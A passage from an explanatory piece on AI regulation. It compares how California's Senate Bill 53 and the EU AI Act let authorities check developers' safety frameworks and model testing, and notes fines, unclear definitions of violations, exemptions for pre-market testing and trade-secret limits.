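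California relies more on the company's own documents, and Senate Bill 53 gives the state no general power to test models itself. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Precise promises make violations easier to identify. A regulator can check the records if a framework says that every biology test will use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but has little to check if the framework says only that testing will be "appropriate".

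The European Commission's powers have limits too. The AI Act doesn't cover research, testing or development done before a model goes on the market, and it isn't clear how far this exempts a company's tests of unreleased models. The Commission must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so it could judge whether a company's testing was sound without the public ever seeing the evidence.
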